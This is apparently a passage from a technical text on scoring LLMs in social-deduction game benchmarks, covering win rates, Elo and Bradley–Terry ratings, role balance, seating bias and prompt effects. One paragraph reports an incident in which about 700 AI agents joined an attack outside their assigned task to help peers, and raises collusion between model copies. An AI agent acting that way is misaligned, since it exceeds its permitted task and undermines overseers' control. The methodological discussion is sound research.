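A benchmark built on games has to turn wins and losses into a score for each model. The simplest score is the win rate, the share of games a model wins. It depends on how many games the model played, which roles it drew and which opponents it faced. More complex ratings correct for some of this, but they need extra assumptions.

### Win rates and chance

A win rate $p$ over $n$ games has the same standard error as accuracy on a question set, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. In SpyGame, where the tested model always plays the spy, GPT-4 won 33% of 100 games and GPT-3.5-Turbo won 21%. The standard error of the difference combines both:

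$$\sqrt{\frac{0.33\cdot0.67}{100}+\frac{0.21\cdot0.79}{100}}\approx0.06$$

GPT-4's lead of 0.12 is therefore just under two standard errors. Two equally good models would be at least this far apart about 5% of the time. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* also reports two repeat runs. Including them would put the lead at about 2.5 standard errors if all 300 GPT-4 games were independent, but they probably aren't quite, since the runs draw on the same 50 word pairs.

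Smaller differences take far more games to detect. Suppose a model's true win rate is 55% and a tester wants to show that it is better than 50%. With 100 games, the tester has about a 17% chance of getting a significant result at the usual 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly 780 games. If the 50% is instead a second model's win rate, also estimated from games, each model needs about 1,560. In SocialGym, each model plays most of the games 54 times, so a single win rate near 50% has a standard error of almost seven percentage points.

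### Correcting for roles

More games don't help if the models play different mixes of roles. Take a version of Werewolf in which the Werewolves usually win, and two models with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As a Werewolf | wins 75% of 20 games | wins 70% of 60 games |
| On the village side | wins 35% of 80 games | wins 30% of 40 games |
| Overall win rate | 43% | 54% |
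| Average of the two roles | 55% | 50% |

Model A is five points better in both roles but looks eleven points worse overall because it drew the easier role less often. Averaging the two roles with equal weight removes this distortion. Scheduling every model to play each role equally often prevents it.

The average player in a team game doesn't win half the time, even when roles are dealt fairly. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats of Werewolf in 500 games for each of several rule sets. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of games. Six of the eight players are on the village side, so an average player would win about 62% of games, and a model that won 60% would be below average.

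The researchers then changed the rules to make the game more even. Forbidding the Doctor to protect itself left the village's win rate almost unchanged, at 72.4%. The rate fell to 60.6% when tied votes eliminated nobody and the speaking order was fixed. The final rules, which also rotate the speaking order and forbid protecting the same player twice in a row, brought it to 56.7%, a drop small enough to be chance. Most of the measured effect came with the new rules on ties and speaking order, although the paper presents the changes mainly as a remedy for a Seer who reveals its role and then relies on the Doctor's protection.

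### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

A win rate also ignores the strength of the opponents. Winning 60% of games against strong models is a better result than winning 60% against weak ones. An Elo-scale rating, which comes from chess, accounts for this by giving every model a number $R$ so that the difference between two numbers predicts how often one model beats the other:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

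GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 430 points in Blood on the Clocktower gives $10^{-430/400}\approx0.084$, and $1/1.084$ is about 92%.

| Rating difference | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences between ratings matter, so each leaderboard can use a different reference point. SocialGym sets the average rating to 1000, while Game Arena sets the weakest model's rating to 0. A rating of 1100 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with 1100 on another.

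In chess, players' ratings change after every game. Each player gains or loses a fixed factor, often 32, times the difference between the actual result and the expected one. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, A wins the first game and B wins the second. After the first game, A has 1016 and B has 984. Because B is now rated lower, its win earns 17.5 points rather than 16. Although each has won once, B finishes ahead, at 1001.5 to A's 998.5, because it won last.

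That makes sense for people, whose recent games say more about their current strength. A language model with fixed weights doesn't improve between games, so the order shouldn't count. Most benchmarks therefore use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength $s$ and sets

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

With $R=400\log_{10}s$, this is the same formula as Elo's, but a program finds the ratings that make all the results together most likely. He and colleagues chose this method partly because the order of the games doesn't affect it and partly because six matches per pair would be too few for game-by-game updates to settle.

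They also pull all ratings slightly towards the average, because otherwise a model that won every game would get an infinite rating. The pull has the most effect where there is little data, so SocialGym's ratings for single games are closer to 1000 than you would expect from its overall ratings.

In a team game, a tester must also decide what counts as one result. SocialGym compares every player on one team with every player on the other, so a Werewolves match with two players against four counts as eight wins, and a Spyfall match as three. The hidden-role games therefore account for 48% of the results behind a model's overall rating but only 32% of its matches.

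He and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing results at random from the recorded ones and checking how much the ratings change. Because they redraw pairwise results rather than whole matches, they treat the eight results from one Werewolves match as separate evidence. Those eight results are always identical, so the published confidence intervals are almost certainly too narrow.

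### When the lower-rated model wins

Elo-scale ratings use a single number per model to predict the result of every pairing. Game Arena's poker results show how this can fail. Ten models played two-player Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair. The harness dealt every sequence of 100 hands twice and swapped the players' cards the second time, so the luck of the deal largely cancelled out. A model's score is the number of big blinds (a compulsory bet) it wins per 100 hands.

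GPT-5 mini came last, losing 95 big blinds per 100 hands, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview won 5. Yet GPT-5 mini won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% of those against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. If a match is one sequence of 100 hands, each pair played 200 matches, and chance could plausibly explain the 55% but not the 65%.

The models' playing styles plausibly explain this. GPT-5 mini made an opening raise with 98% of its hands. The two Gemini models folded to such raises most often, 44% of the time for Pro and 34% for Flash. An opponent that folds so often loses many small pots to a player that raises almost every hand. Grok 4, which folded only 13% of the time, won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

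Part of the contradiction also arises because the overall score counts chips rather than matches won, so one large loss can outweigh several small wins. Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, but it finished third overall because it won by large margins. A ranking by matches would place it lower.

The assumption seems to hold better in SocialGym. He et al. grouped each model's opponents as stronger, similar or weaker, and compared the model's actual win rate against each group with the rate its rating predicts. The two rates were within two percentage points of each other in 21 of 25 cases. But the check pools 18 games and several opponents, so it could miss a pairing like the one between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

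### TrueSkill and teams

TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players in online games, describes a player's skill with an estimate and the uncertainty of that estimate. A new player typically starts with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of about 8.3. The uncertainty shrinks as results come in, so an unexpected result changes a new player's estimate much more than an established player's. Leaderboards often rank players by the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so that a few lucky wins don't put a newcomer on top.

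TrueSkill can also rate individual players from team games. It treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' skills and raises every member's rating after a win. If a strong and a weak model always play together, their results can't show which one contributed more. Their ratings separate only once they have played with different teammates.

Standard TrueSkill doesn't account for which side has the advantage. If the Werewolves win most games, a model that often plays a Werewolf will gain points from playing that side. A tester can give each model a separate rating for each side, but then has to decide how much each side counts towards the overall rating.

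### Game-theoretic evaluation

Half the players in Game Arena's Werewolf are plain Villagers and one in eight is the Seer. An ordinary average over games therefore mostly measures how well a model plays a Villager, and a model can play the Seer badly without lowering its average much. Question sets have the same problem when they contain many similar questions.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this problem with 500 prompts and 17 models, whose answers Gemini 1.5 Pro judged in pairs. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself had done badly. The copies contained no new information, but its Elo rank fell sharply once there were 250 of them. Under the researchers' own method, it stayed first even with 500. Liu and colleagues warn that Gemini 1.5 Pro may favour its own answers, so its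 first place means little, but the two methods can still be compared because both use the same judgements.

Their method, game-theoretic evaluation, treats the evaluation itself as a game. Game Arena adapts it to Werewolf as follows:

1. For every model $m$ and role $r$, calculate the win rate $v(m,r)$.
2. Imagine three players. One picks a role $r$, and the other two pick the models $a$ and $b$.
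3. The player who picked $a$ scores $v(a,r)-v(b,r)$, and the player who picked $b$ scores the opposite. The player who picked the role scores the size of the gap, $|v(a,r)-v(b,r)|$, and so prefers roles that separate the models.
4. Find an equilibrium, which here is a set of probabilities $x$ for the combinations of role and models such that no player would gain by departing from its assigned choice. If there are several, take the one that spreads the probability most widely.
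5. Rate each model by its average margin over the opponents and roles in that equilibrium.

Apart from an adjustment for noise, the rating of model $m$ is

$$\text{rating}(m)=\sum_{r}\sum_{b}x(r,b)\,\bigl[v(m,r)-v(b,r)\bigr]$$

where $x(r,b)$ is the probability of meeting opponent $b$ in role $r$. The part of the sum that belongs to one role is that role's contribution. For example, suppose the equilibrium picks the Werewolf half the time, the Seer 30% of the time and the Villager 20% of the time. A model that is 2 points better than its opponents as a Werewolf, 10 points worse as the Seer and equal as a Villager gets $+1-3+0=-2$ points. Almost any average would show that it is slightly weak, but the contributions also show where.

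The best model scores close to zero because the opponents in the equilibrium are mostly as strong as it is. Exact copies of a prompt or role don't affect the equilibrium, because a copy shares the original's probability instead of adding to it. This isn't guaranteed for near-copies, although the rankings changed only gradually in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

A role's contribution depends on how well the model plays the role and how much weight the equilibrium gives that role. A model could be poor as the Doctor and lose hardly any points if most other models are equally poor. Game Arena's adjustment for noise is also open to question. Before solving for the equilibrium, it replaces the differences in win rate with the probability that one model would come out ahead of the other if both rates varied randomly. As published, the adjustment uses the variation of a single game, however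 many games were played, so it compresses well-established differences as much as doubtful ones.

### Game Arena's Werewolf ranking

The Game Arena paper appeared in September 2026 and covers models available in February, all of which now have successors. Eight of them played 31,472 eight-player games of Werewolf. The table gives their game-theoretic ratings and the Elo-scale ratings from the same games, with 95% confidence intervals.

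| Model | Game-theoretic rating | Elo-scale rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) | 151 (144–160) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) | 124 (116–132) |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) | 122 (115–130) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) | 110 (103–119) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) | 96 (89–105) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) | 50 (43–59) |
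| Grok 4 | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) | 39 (33–48) |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) | 0 (fixed) |

Both methods rank the models in the same order, as do two voting methods that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried, so the more complicated game-theoretic method adds little here if only the ranking matters. They argue that its ratings separate the models more clearly. They do separate Gemini 3 Flash Preview from GPT-5.2 more clearly, and Claude Opus 4.5 from Sonnet 4.5. But the Elo-scale rating separates the two Gemini models more clearly, and it puts Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and Grok 4 11 points apart, while they are practically tied on the game-theoretic scale.

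Its main benefit is the breakdown by role. The two Gemini models had positive contributions on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had negative contributions as the Seer, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that these models struggled to share what they had learned without drawing suspicion. GPT-5 mini had strongly negative contributions in every role. A plain table of win rates by role would probably show the same weaknesses and be easier to check.

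The Elo-scale ratings span only 151 points, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview would finish ahead of GPT-5 mini about 70% of the time. In Game Arena's chess, the range is 1,325 points. A chess player controls all of its side's moves, whereas a Werewolf player in Game Arena is one of eight and often has other models as teammates. Even a very good Werewolf player therefore has limited influence on the result. The 430-point gap in Blood on the Clocktower comes from games in which one model played a whole team, so rating gaps from the two designs are not comparable, even though both use the same formula.

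Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also estimated how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another in a given role, to separate a model's effect from that of its teammates. Substituting Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised the estimated win rate in every role, whichever model it replaced. The effect of substituting Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the role and the model it replaced.

They also looked for cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The full set of games has none, but random samples of 1,000 games from it contained about two cycles each on average. A small tournament can therefore show cycles that are due only to chance.

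Other measures were less useful than the game results. About 65% of each model's identifications were correct, and all the models scored close to the maximum for successful voting. According to the paper, capable models settle on a common target during the discussion, so the final vote mostly reflects that agreement. Vote accuracy did distinguish among the models in SocialGym, which were weaker and more varied, with scores from 16% to 77%.

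### What 210 games can show

Foaster's Werewolf benchmark of 2025 had far less data. Seven models played 210 six-player games, which is ten for each pair and 60 for each model. One model played both Werewolves and the other played the four villagers. The Decoder reports these results:

| Model | Rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1492 | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1261 | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1188 | |
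| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 1176 | |
| GPT-5-mini | 1173 | |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 1130 | |
| GPT-oss-120B | 980 | 15% |

GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games, so it is clearly first, but the order of the models in the middle is uncertain. Over 60 games, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which corresponds to roughly 45 rating points. Only 15 rating points separate Gemini 2.5 Flash from GPT-5-mini.

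The ratings also understate the differences between the models. The Elo formula predicts that GPT-5, rated 1492, should win about 87% of its games against these six opponents, but it won almost 97%. GPT-oss-120B should have won about 21% and won 15%. One would expect this if all models started with the same rating and 60 games were too few for their ratings to separate fully.

Foaster also recorded how often the village voted out one of its own members when a given model played the Werewolves. For GPT-5, this was 93% on both the first and second days. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 60% to 44%, and for Kimi-K2 from 53% to 30%. Each model played the Werewolves in only 30 games, but the difference between GPT-5 and the others is too large to be chance. These figures help explain the wins, since most of the other models were less able to mislead the village once it had more evidence.

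### Separate ratings for each side

SocialGym gives each model two ratings in every hidden-role game, one for the majority side and one for the minority side. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini has the highest majority-side rating of the ten models, 1296, but its rating as a spy (the minority side) is only average, at 1076. Qwen2.5-3B is about as good a spy (1050) but has the lowest majority-side rating, 603. A single rating for Resistance would show that GPT-5-mini is the better player, but not that nearly all of its advantage comes from the majority side.

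Such gaps are common. Ten models and six games give 60 pairs of ratings, and in 37 of those pairs the two ratings differ by more than 100 points. The median gap is 190 points.

Some of the gap between a model's ratings in different roles comes from the rules of the game. To measure that part, He and colleagues had all players move at random. In Chameleon, random play gives the Chameleon a 200-point advantage. All ten models are rated higher as the Chameleon, by 52 to 540 points, and on average they add 138 points to the advantage built into the rules. Resistance is balanced under random play, so GPT-5-mini's gap in that game reflects how it plays.

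In Undercover, SocialGym's version of Who is the Spy, the models' ratings range from 815 to 1521 as civilians but only from 781 to 995 as spies. Strong models outperform weak ones by much more as civilians, who try to find the spy, than as spies, so a model's overall rating in this game depends mostly on how well it plays a civilian.

### Would the ranking repeat?

A rating is of little use if another set of games would produce a different order. He and colleagues tested this by splitting the matches into two random halves, ranking the models on each half and calculating the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Because each half has only half the data, they then estimate the reliability of the full set with the Spearman–Brown formula:

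$$r_{\text{full}}=\frac{2r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

A correlation of 0.89 between the halves, for example, gives a reliability of 0.94.

| Type of game | Number of games | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles | 6 | 0.94 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.90 |
| Simple strategic choices, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0.89 |
| Bargaining and trading | 2 | 0.68 |
| Alliances and open voting | 2 | 0.55 |
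| All competitive games | 18 | 0.97 |

The ranking from the hidden-role games is very stable, but the rankings from the two categories with only two games each are much less stable. The high reliability figures are partly due to the choice of models, which differ widely in strength. A few games are enough to show that GPT-5-mini is better than Qwen3-1.7B. If all ten models had been about as good as GPT-5-mini, the same number of matches would have given a lower reliability.

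### Comparing the rules with a model judge

He et al. also checked whether a model judge's grades would agree with the results the rules produce. Qwen3.8-27B read the complete transcript of every match and graded each player on SOTOPIA's seven scales. Among 15,501 pairs of players who finished the same match with different results, the player with the better result had the higher average grade in 92.5% of pairs, counting tied grades as half.

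This agreement is weaker support for both methods than it seems, because the transcript includes the outcome of the game. One of the seven scales measures whether a player achieved its goal, and a judge can grade that scale just by reading who won. Without that scale, agreement fell to 81.0%. Even that figure is probably too high, because knowing the winner can also make that player's earlier moves look more skilful. A better test would end the transcript just before the final vote and ask the judge to grade the players on what it has read.

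The judge's average grades rank the ten models almost exactly as the Elo-scale ratings do, with a correlation of 0.98. Since the grades partly follow the results, this is weak evidence that the games measure social skill.

### Cost

SocialGym's tournament cost $170, or less than four cents per match, not counting the seven models the researchers ran on their own machines.

Model calls are a fairer basis than price for comparing games with question sets. One game result carries about as much statistical information as one answer to a question, since each is either a success or a failure. But an average SocialGym match takes 34 calls, while a question usually takes one. The 780 games needed to distinguish a 55% win rate from 50% would therefore take about 26,500 calls, compared with 780 calls for the same number of questions.

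Games also become more expensive as the number of models grows. A new model can answer a fixed question set on its own. To join the ten models already in SocialGym's six hidden-role games on the same terms, it would have to play 360 matches, six against each model in each game. Whoever runs the matches would also have to pay for the opponents' moves.

In SocialGym, a random fifth of the matches gives nearly the same overall ranking as all of them (a correlation of 0.94), at about a fifth of the cost. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say that playing a fixed number of games per pair wastes effort on one-sided pairings, and they plan a scheduler that gives more games to closely matched models. Testers can also have different models play the same deal from the same seat, as Game Arena does in poker, which reduces the effect of luck without adding games.

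## How opponents, seating and prompts change the result

The result of a game depends on the tested model's skill, but also on factors such as its seat, opponents and prompt. Some of these effects average out over many games, but others still affect the rating however many games the tester adds.

### Votes without any evidence

*Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* measured the effect of seating by having every SpyGame player give a row of dots as its clue. The players had no evidence about who the spy was, so unbiased players would have spread their votes evenly.

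| Position | Votes by speaking order | Votes by place in the list of options |
|---|---|---|
| First | 32% | 43% |
| Second | 28% | 7% |
| Third | 20% | 50% |
| Fourth | 20% | (three options only) |
| Even split | 25% | 33% |

The list has three options because players can't vote for themselves. The paper comments on how popular the first option was, but the last drew even more votes. It also points to a similar bias in multiple-choice questions, where option labels can sway a model's answer. This bias affects only the model's own score in a question set, but in a game it can lead to another player's elimination.

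The order in which candidates are listed could by itself decide games. If the harness always lists them in numerical order, Player 1 is the first option on all three of the other players' ballots, and Player 4 is the last. With the shares above, Player 4 would receive about 38% of all votes, Player 1 33%, Player 3 16% and Player 2 14%. The same spy would therefore look far more skilful as Player 2 than as Player 4.

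The players' names also affected the votes. Among players called Aaron One, Barbara Two, Charlie Three and David Four, the votes favoured Charlie and David. Among Jack, Mary, Alice and Tom, they favoured Jack and Tom. "Player 1" to "Player 4" gave the most even votes, so the main experiments used those names. The names themselves may not have caused the preference for Jack and Tom, because if the ballot listed the players in that order, the preference for the first and last options would explain it.

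### Speaking order in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the dots test with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest equivalent is *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), in which ten models played 14,000 games of Mini-Mafia, a four-player game with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the first night, the mafioso always kills a villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors speak in random order over two rounds and then vote without seeing each other's votes. The mafioso and the detective normally vote against each other, so the remaining villager decides the game.

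Detectives gained 7.1 percentage points (±0.8) when they spoke last, which is worth about 50 rating points in an otherwise even game. Players called Bob did 2.2 points (±0.7) better than players called Diana. The harness used four names, and if Bob and Diana were the best and worst of them, the true gap is probably a little smaller.

Late speakers had an advantage in both experiments, but perhaps for different reasons. In the dots test, they had nothing to say, so the uneven votes came only from bias. In Mini-Mafia, the last speaker can answer an accusation and nobody can reply, which would help a human player as well.

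Speaking first can also be an advantage. *When Order Matters* (2026) covers debates in which one strong model and two weak ones work towards an answer. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had 21 points more influence on the final majority answer, and the group was more accurate. The first speaker in a debate can set the answer that the others start from, but speaking first in a deduction game gives the other players something to suspect. A designer therefore can't assume that one position is always best and has to balance the speaking order.

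### What shuffling fixes

To offset position effects, SpyGame shuffles both the speaking order and the list of options. This works well for averages. In a game with three speakers, a model that plays 60 games will typically speak last in a third of them, plus or minus six percentage points. If speaking last raises a model's win rate by 7.1 points, this imbalance shifts its overall win rate by less than half a point, while the ordinary standard error of that rate is about 6.5 points. He et al., who shuffle the seats in SocialGym, fitted one set of ratings to early seats and another to late seats. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, with the same two models at the top.

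Shuffling the player order spreads the bias evenly across models but doesn't remove it from individual games. Votes may still partly follow the order in which players are listed, so each result carries less information about skill and the tester needs more games to separate two models. Averaging over seats also hides whether one model depends more than another on speaking last.

The speaking order can instead rotate during a game. In the eight-player Werewolf set-up of *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the opening speaker moves one place down the list each day. A game that ends on the third day has had only three opening speakers, so the tester must still vary the seats between games. Some rules let a player choose the speaking order, so the harness cannot balance it. In the version of Werewolf that *Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025) describes,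 this player holds the title of Sheriff, and choosing the order is part of the strategy.

### Weak hosts, round-robins and teams of copies

Playing the Werewolves in SocialGym, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games against the other models but 37% against villagers played by GPT-5-mini. The model, role and rules were the same, so the difference comes mainly from the opponents.

Costa and Vicente describe this dependence with a formula. If $p$ is the probability that the mafioso wins, then

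$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=v\,(m-d)$$

where $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ the detective's skill at passing on what it knows, and $v$ the villager's sensitivity to the difference. The table compares two mafiosos, one leading the detective by 0.5 and the other by 1.

| Villager's sensitivity $v$ | Win rate with a lead of 0.5 | Win rate with a lead of 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
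| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 6 points |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 11 points |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |

If the villager votes at random, two models being compared as the mafioso will look equally good. Claude Sonnet 4's votes as the villager were close to random, with 50.6% correct, compared with 85.7% for Grok 3 Mini. A tester who used only Claude Sonnet 4 as the villager would learn little about which model deceives best.

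The formula predicted results reasonably well for combinations of models that Costa and Vicente had left out when fitting it. Its error was 77% smaller than that of predicting 50% every time, though that is a weak baseline. One model filled at least two of the three seats in all of these combinations, so the formula remains untested for three different models. It was least accurate where the mafioso was expected to win most often.

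SpyGame always uses three GPT-3.5-Turbo players as hosts, so its score measures only how well a model can hide from GPT-3.5-Turbo. New models are easy to compare because the opponents never change. But weak hosts may miss a subtle clue or suspect a good one, and a spy that has learned their habits could score well without being able to deceive other players.

A round-robin measures a model's average performance against a group of opponents. The model's win rate depends on who is in the group, but a rating can correct for that. He et al. refitted each model's overall rating three times, using only games against the strongest, middle or weakest opponents, and the ratings changed by just 8 points on average. This check could also miss a single odd pairing.

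When a team is made up of copies of one model, the score measures how well that model works with itself. If the same model plays both sides, as in the 37% result, the score shows only which side it plays better. If the model became equally better at hiding as a Werewolf and at finding Werewolves, the Werewolves might still win 37% of games.

### Do copies help each other?

Models that grade text often favour text written by the same model. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this finding to how agents treat one another. It also recounts an incident in which about 700 agents joined an attack outside their assigned task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents joined out of "a general inclination to help their peers", at some risk to their own tasks, though commentators dispute the reason. In a social-deduction game, helping a copy on the other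 side would mean playing to lose, and nobody seems to have measured whether models do this.

Labels that show each player's model family can bias how agents treat one another. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested mixed groups with such labels, some of them deliberately wrong, and showed that the agents' bias towards their own group came from the label in the prompt. A simple remedy is to give players neutral names such as "Player 3".

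Giving players neutral names doesn't hide their writing styles. When one model plays both Werewolves and another plays all the villagers, the Werewolves may write like each other and unlike everyone else. A villager could then identify them by style, without reasoning about the game. Mixing models within each team, as Game Arena's Werewolf often does, reduces this risk.

Copies of the same model don't always cooperate well, even when they are on the same team. In SocialGym, Werewolves played by Qwen3-1.7B cast 36% of their daytime votes against their living partner, another copy of the model that they knew was also a Werewolf. Werewolves played by GPT-5-mini never did this.

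### Ratings when the pool changes

A model's rating can change even if the model plays no better or worse. If ten models have an average rating of 1000 and an eleventh joins with a rating of 1300, the average rises to about 1027. A leaderboard that keeps its average at 1000 then has to subtract 27 points from every model's rating, which leaves the gaps between models the same.

The pool of opponents can also affect the ranking. In the first stage of the MindGames competition, the organisers kept weak baseline agents online so that entrants always had an opponent. *MINDGAMES* reports that agents could inflate their ratings by beating these baselines repeatedly. For the final stage, the organisers mostly matched entrants with one another, fixed the baselines' ratings and required more games. They still consider the pool too small, and think that more than 15 active agents per track would give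 steadier ratings.

Ratings from different pools of opponents can't be compared, even within one competition. In Secret Mafia, an agent from the team Phoebus won 83% of its 52 games in the division without a limit on model size and received a rating of 13.9. Odyssean's agent won 46% of its games in the division for small models but received a rating of 18.4.

MindGames responded by releasing MG-Ref, a frozen set of opponents from the small-model division. It has three agents for Codenames, Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and four for Secret Mafia. The organisers chose highly ranked agents that made relatively few errors. A new agent can play them at any time, without waiting for a live competition:

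1. The agent plays 198 games, of which 96 are Secret Mafia.
2. Secret Mafia needs six players, so the new agent joins the four reference agents and a second copy of one of them. The schedule rotates which agent appears twice and gives the new agent each seat equally often.
3. Fixed random seeds make the seating, the roles and the order of the games the same for every new agent.
4. After each game, only the new agent's rating changes. The reference agents keep the ratings they had at the end of the competition.
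5. The report lists win rates for each role and the errors on both sides next to the rating.

Two developers can therefore test their agents months apart and compare the results. With 96 games, the 95% confidence interval for a win rate near 50% extends about ten percentage points either way, so MG-Ref can distinguish good agents from poor ones, but not agents of similar skill.

The main drawback is that the opponents will become outdated. They all run on models that were available in 2025 and have fewer than nine billion parameters. Once most new agents beat them nearly every time, the set will be saturated. Developers can also train their agents against a public set of opponents. Several MindGames teams reported that their agents had learned to exploit particular opponents instead of playing well in general, and RLGaming's agents overfitted to certain troop allocations in Colonel Blotto.

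Freezing the ratings also preserves any faults in them. The four Secret Mafia agents got their ratings from matches in which another player almost always made an error. The organisers advise looking at the error figures first, and treating a new agent's Secret Mafia rating only as an estimate of how well it plays against these four opponents.

A player that moves at random is a reference point that stays the same over time. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues fixed such a player's rating at 1000. In the hidden-role games, GPT-5-mini finished 312 points above it and Qwen3-1.7B only 30. Comparison with a random player shows whether a weak model is playing the game at all, but it can't separate strong models because they all beat random play easily. The organisers of a long-running leaderboard would do best to keep a few old opponents for continuity, add new ones regularly and publish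 the results against each group.

### What a strategy text can do

He et al. also tested how much advice in the prompt changes a model's play in three hidden-role games, Werewolves, Spyfall and Resistance. For each one, GPT-5-mini first played ten games against itself. It then read the full records, including the hidden moves, and wrote a playbook of 1,000 to 1,500 words. In the test games, every player on one side had the playbook at the start of its prompt, while the other side was GPT-5-mini without the playbook. Each side played 60 deals per game.

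The playbook for Werewolves contains advice such as keeping a consistent persona and making narrow claims, such as reporting a single first-night inspection. For comparison, the researchers also tested the guides that GPT-5-mini wrote from the rules alone, including the one that recommended "probe votes".

| Side | No added text | Playbook from ten games | Playbook from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
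| Werewolves | 37% | 67% | 18% |
| Villagers | 63% | 72% | 40% |
| Spyfall, spy | 33% | 32% | 33% |
| Spyfall, other players | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| Resistance, Spies | 33% | 37% | 2% |
| Resistance, other players | 67% | 68% | 67% |

The Werewolves' rise from 37% to 67% equals about 215 rating points, and over 60 games it is too large to be chance alone. But when GPT-5-mini revised this playbook three times after further games, the Werewolves won 47%, 55% and 50% of games with the successive revisions. Either the revisions made the advice worse, or the 67% was partly luck. Averaged over all three games and both sides, the first playbook added 51 rating points (95% confidence interval 16 to 90), nearly all of it from Werewolves.

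The playbooks written from the rules cut the average rating by 157 points. The worst advice was for both Spies in Resistance to sabotage every mission they served on together. Two acts of sabotage on one mission expose both Spies, and they won only one game out of 60. When the win rate is close to 0%, small changes in it produce large changes in rating, so this one result accounts for roughly 100 of the 157 points. The playbooks did hurt play, but the exact size of the loss means little, because a second win would have reduced it to about 136 points.

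The same methods had different effects on Qwen3-32B, which wrote its own texts. The playbooks it wrote from ten games added 22 points on average, with an interval that includes zero, and those it wrote from the rules added 16. The playbooks from the rules didn't recommend probe votes or double sabotage. The effect evidently depends on the particular advice, which a tester can't predict from the method that produced it.

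### Comparing models under one prompt

A leaderboard that gives every model the same prompt measures how well each model plays with that prompt. This is fair in that no model gets extra help, but the order might change under an equally reasonable prompt. In SocialGym's overall ranking, 56 points separate GPT-5-mini from GPT-4o in second place. The average gain from advice was 51 points. That figure comes from a smaller set of games, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but advice can evidently matter about as much as the choice between two models next to each other in the ranking. The published confidence intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of prompt, because every match used the same template.

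SocialGym ran its Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off but GPT-5-mini at its default reasoning effort, so the ratings compare those configurations, not the best each model can do. MindGames let teams build their own systems around a model. One team added a layer for memory and deduction, and its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on records of stronger play, the same design had a 45% win rate. A ranking of such agents shows which team built the best system but doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

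Question sets are also sensitive to prompts, as the bias towards certain option labels shows, but this is easy to test. A tester can shuffle the options or reword the instructions and rerun the questions with the same answer key, at one call each. Repeating 60 games, by contrast, takes about 2,000 calls at SocialGym's average of 34 per match. The playbook experiments covered three games and two models, one of which ran on the researchers' own machines, and cost around $300, more than the whole tournament.

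In a game, a prompt given to one side also changes what the other side sees, as happened when the Werewolves called for probe votes. The same prompt might have done no harm against less attentive opponents. Because He and colleagues tested the playbooks only against the same model, the gains and losses may not carry over to a tournament with many opponents.

Evaluators should at least run the main comparison with a prompt that contains only the rules, then repeat a sample of the matches with two or three other wordings. If two models swap ranks when the wording changes, the leaderboard should show them as tied.

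## Whether games and question sets rank models alike

A social-deduction game that tests social skill as well as general reasoning should rank models fairly similarly to general-knowledge tests, more similarly to tests of social reasoning, and differently from both where play depends on something like keeping a secret. If the game tested only what question sets already test, it would rank models in the same order, and the question set would be cheaper to run. A ranking that had nothing in common with the question set's would be suspect, since any game played in words needs some general reasoning. Comparing rankings is one way to check construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is named after.

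Noise also pulls rankings apart. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reliabilities of two tests, the correlation one should expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_A\,r_B}$$

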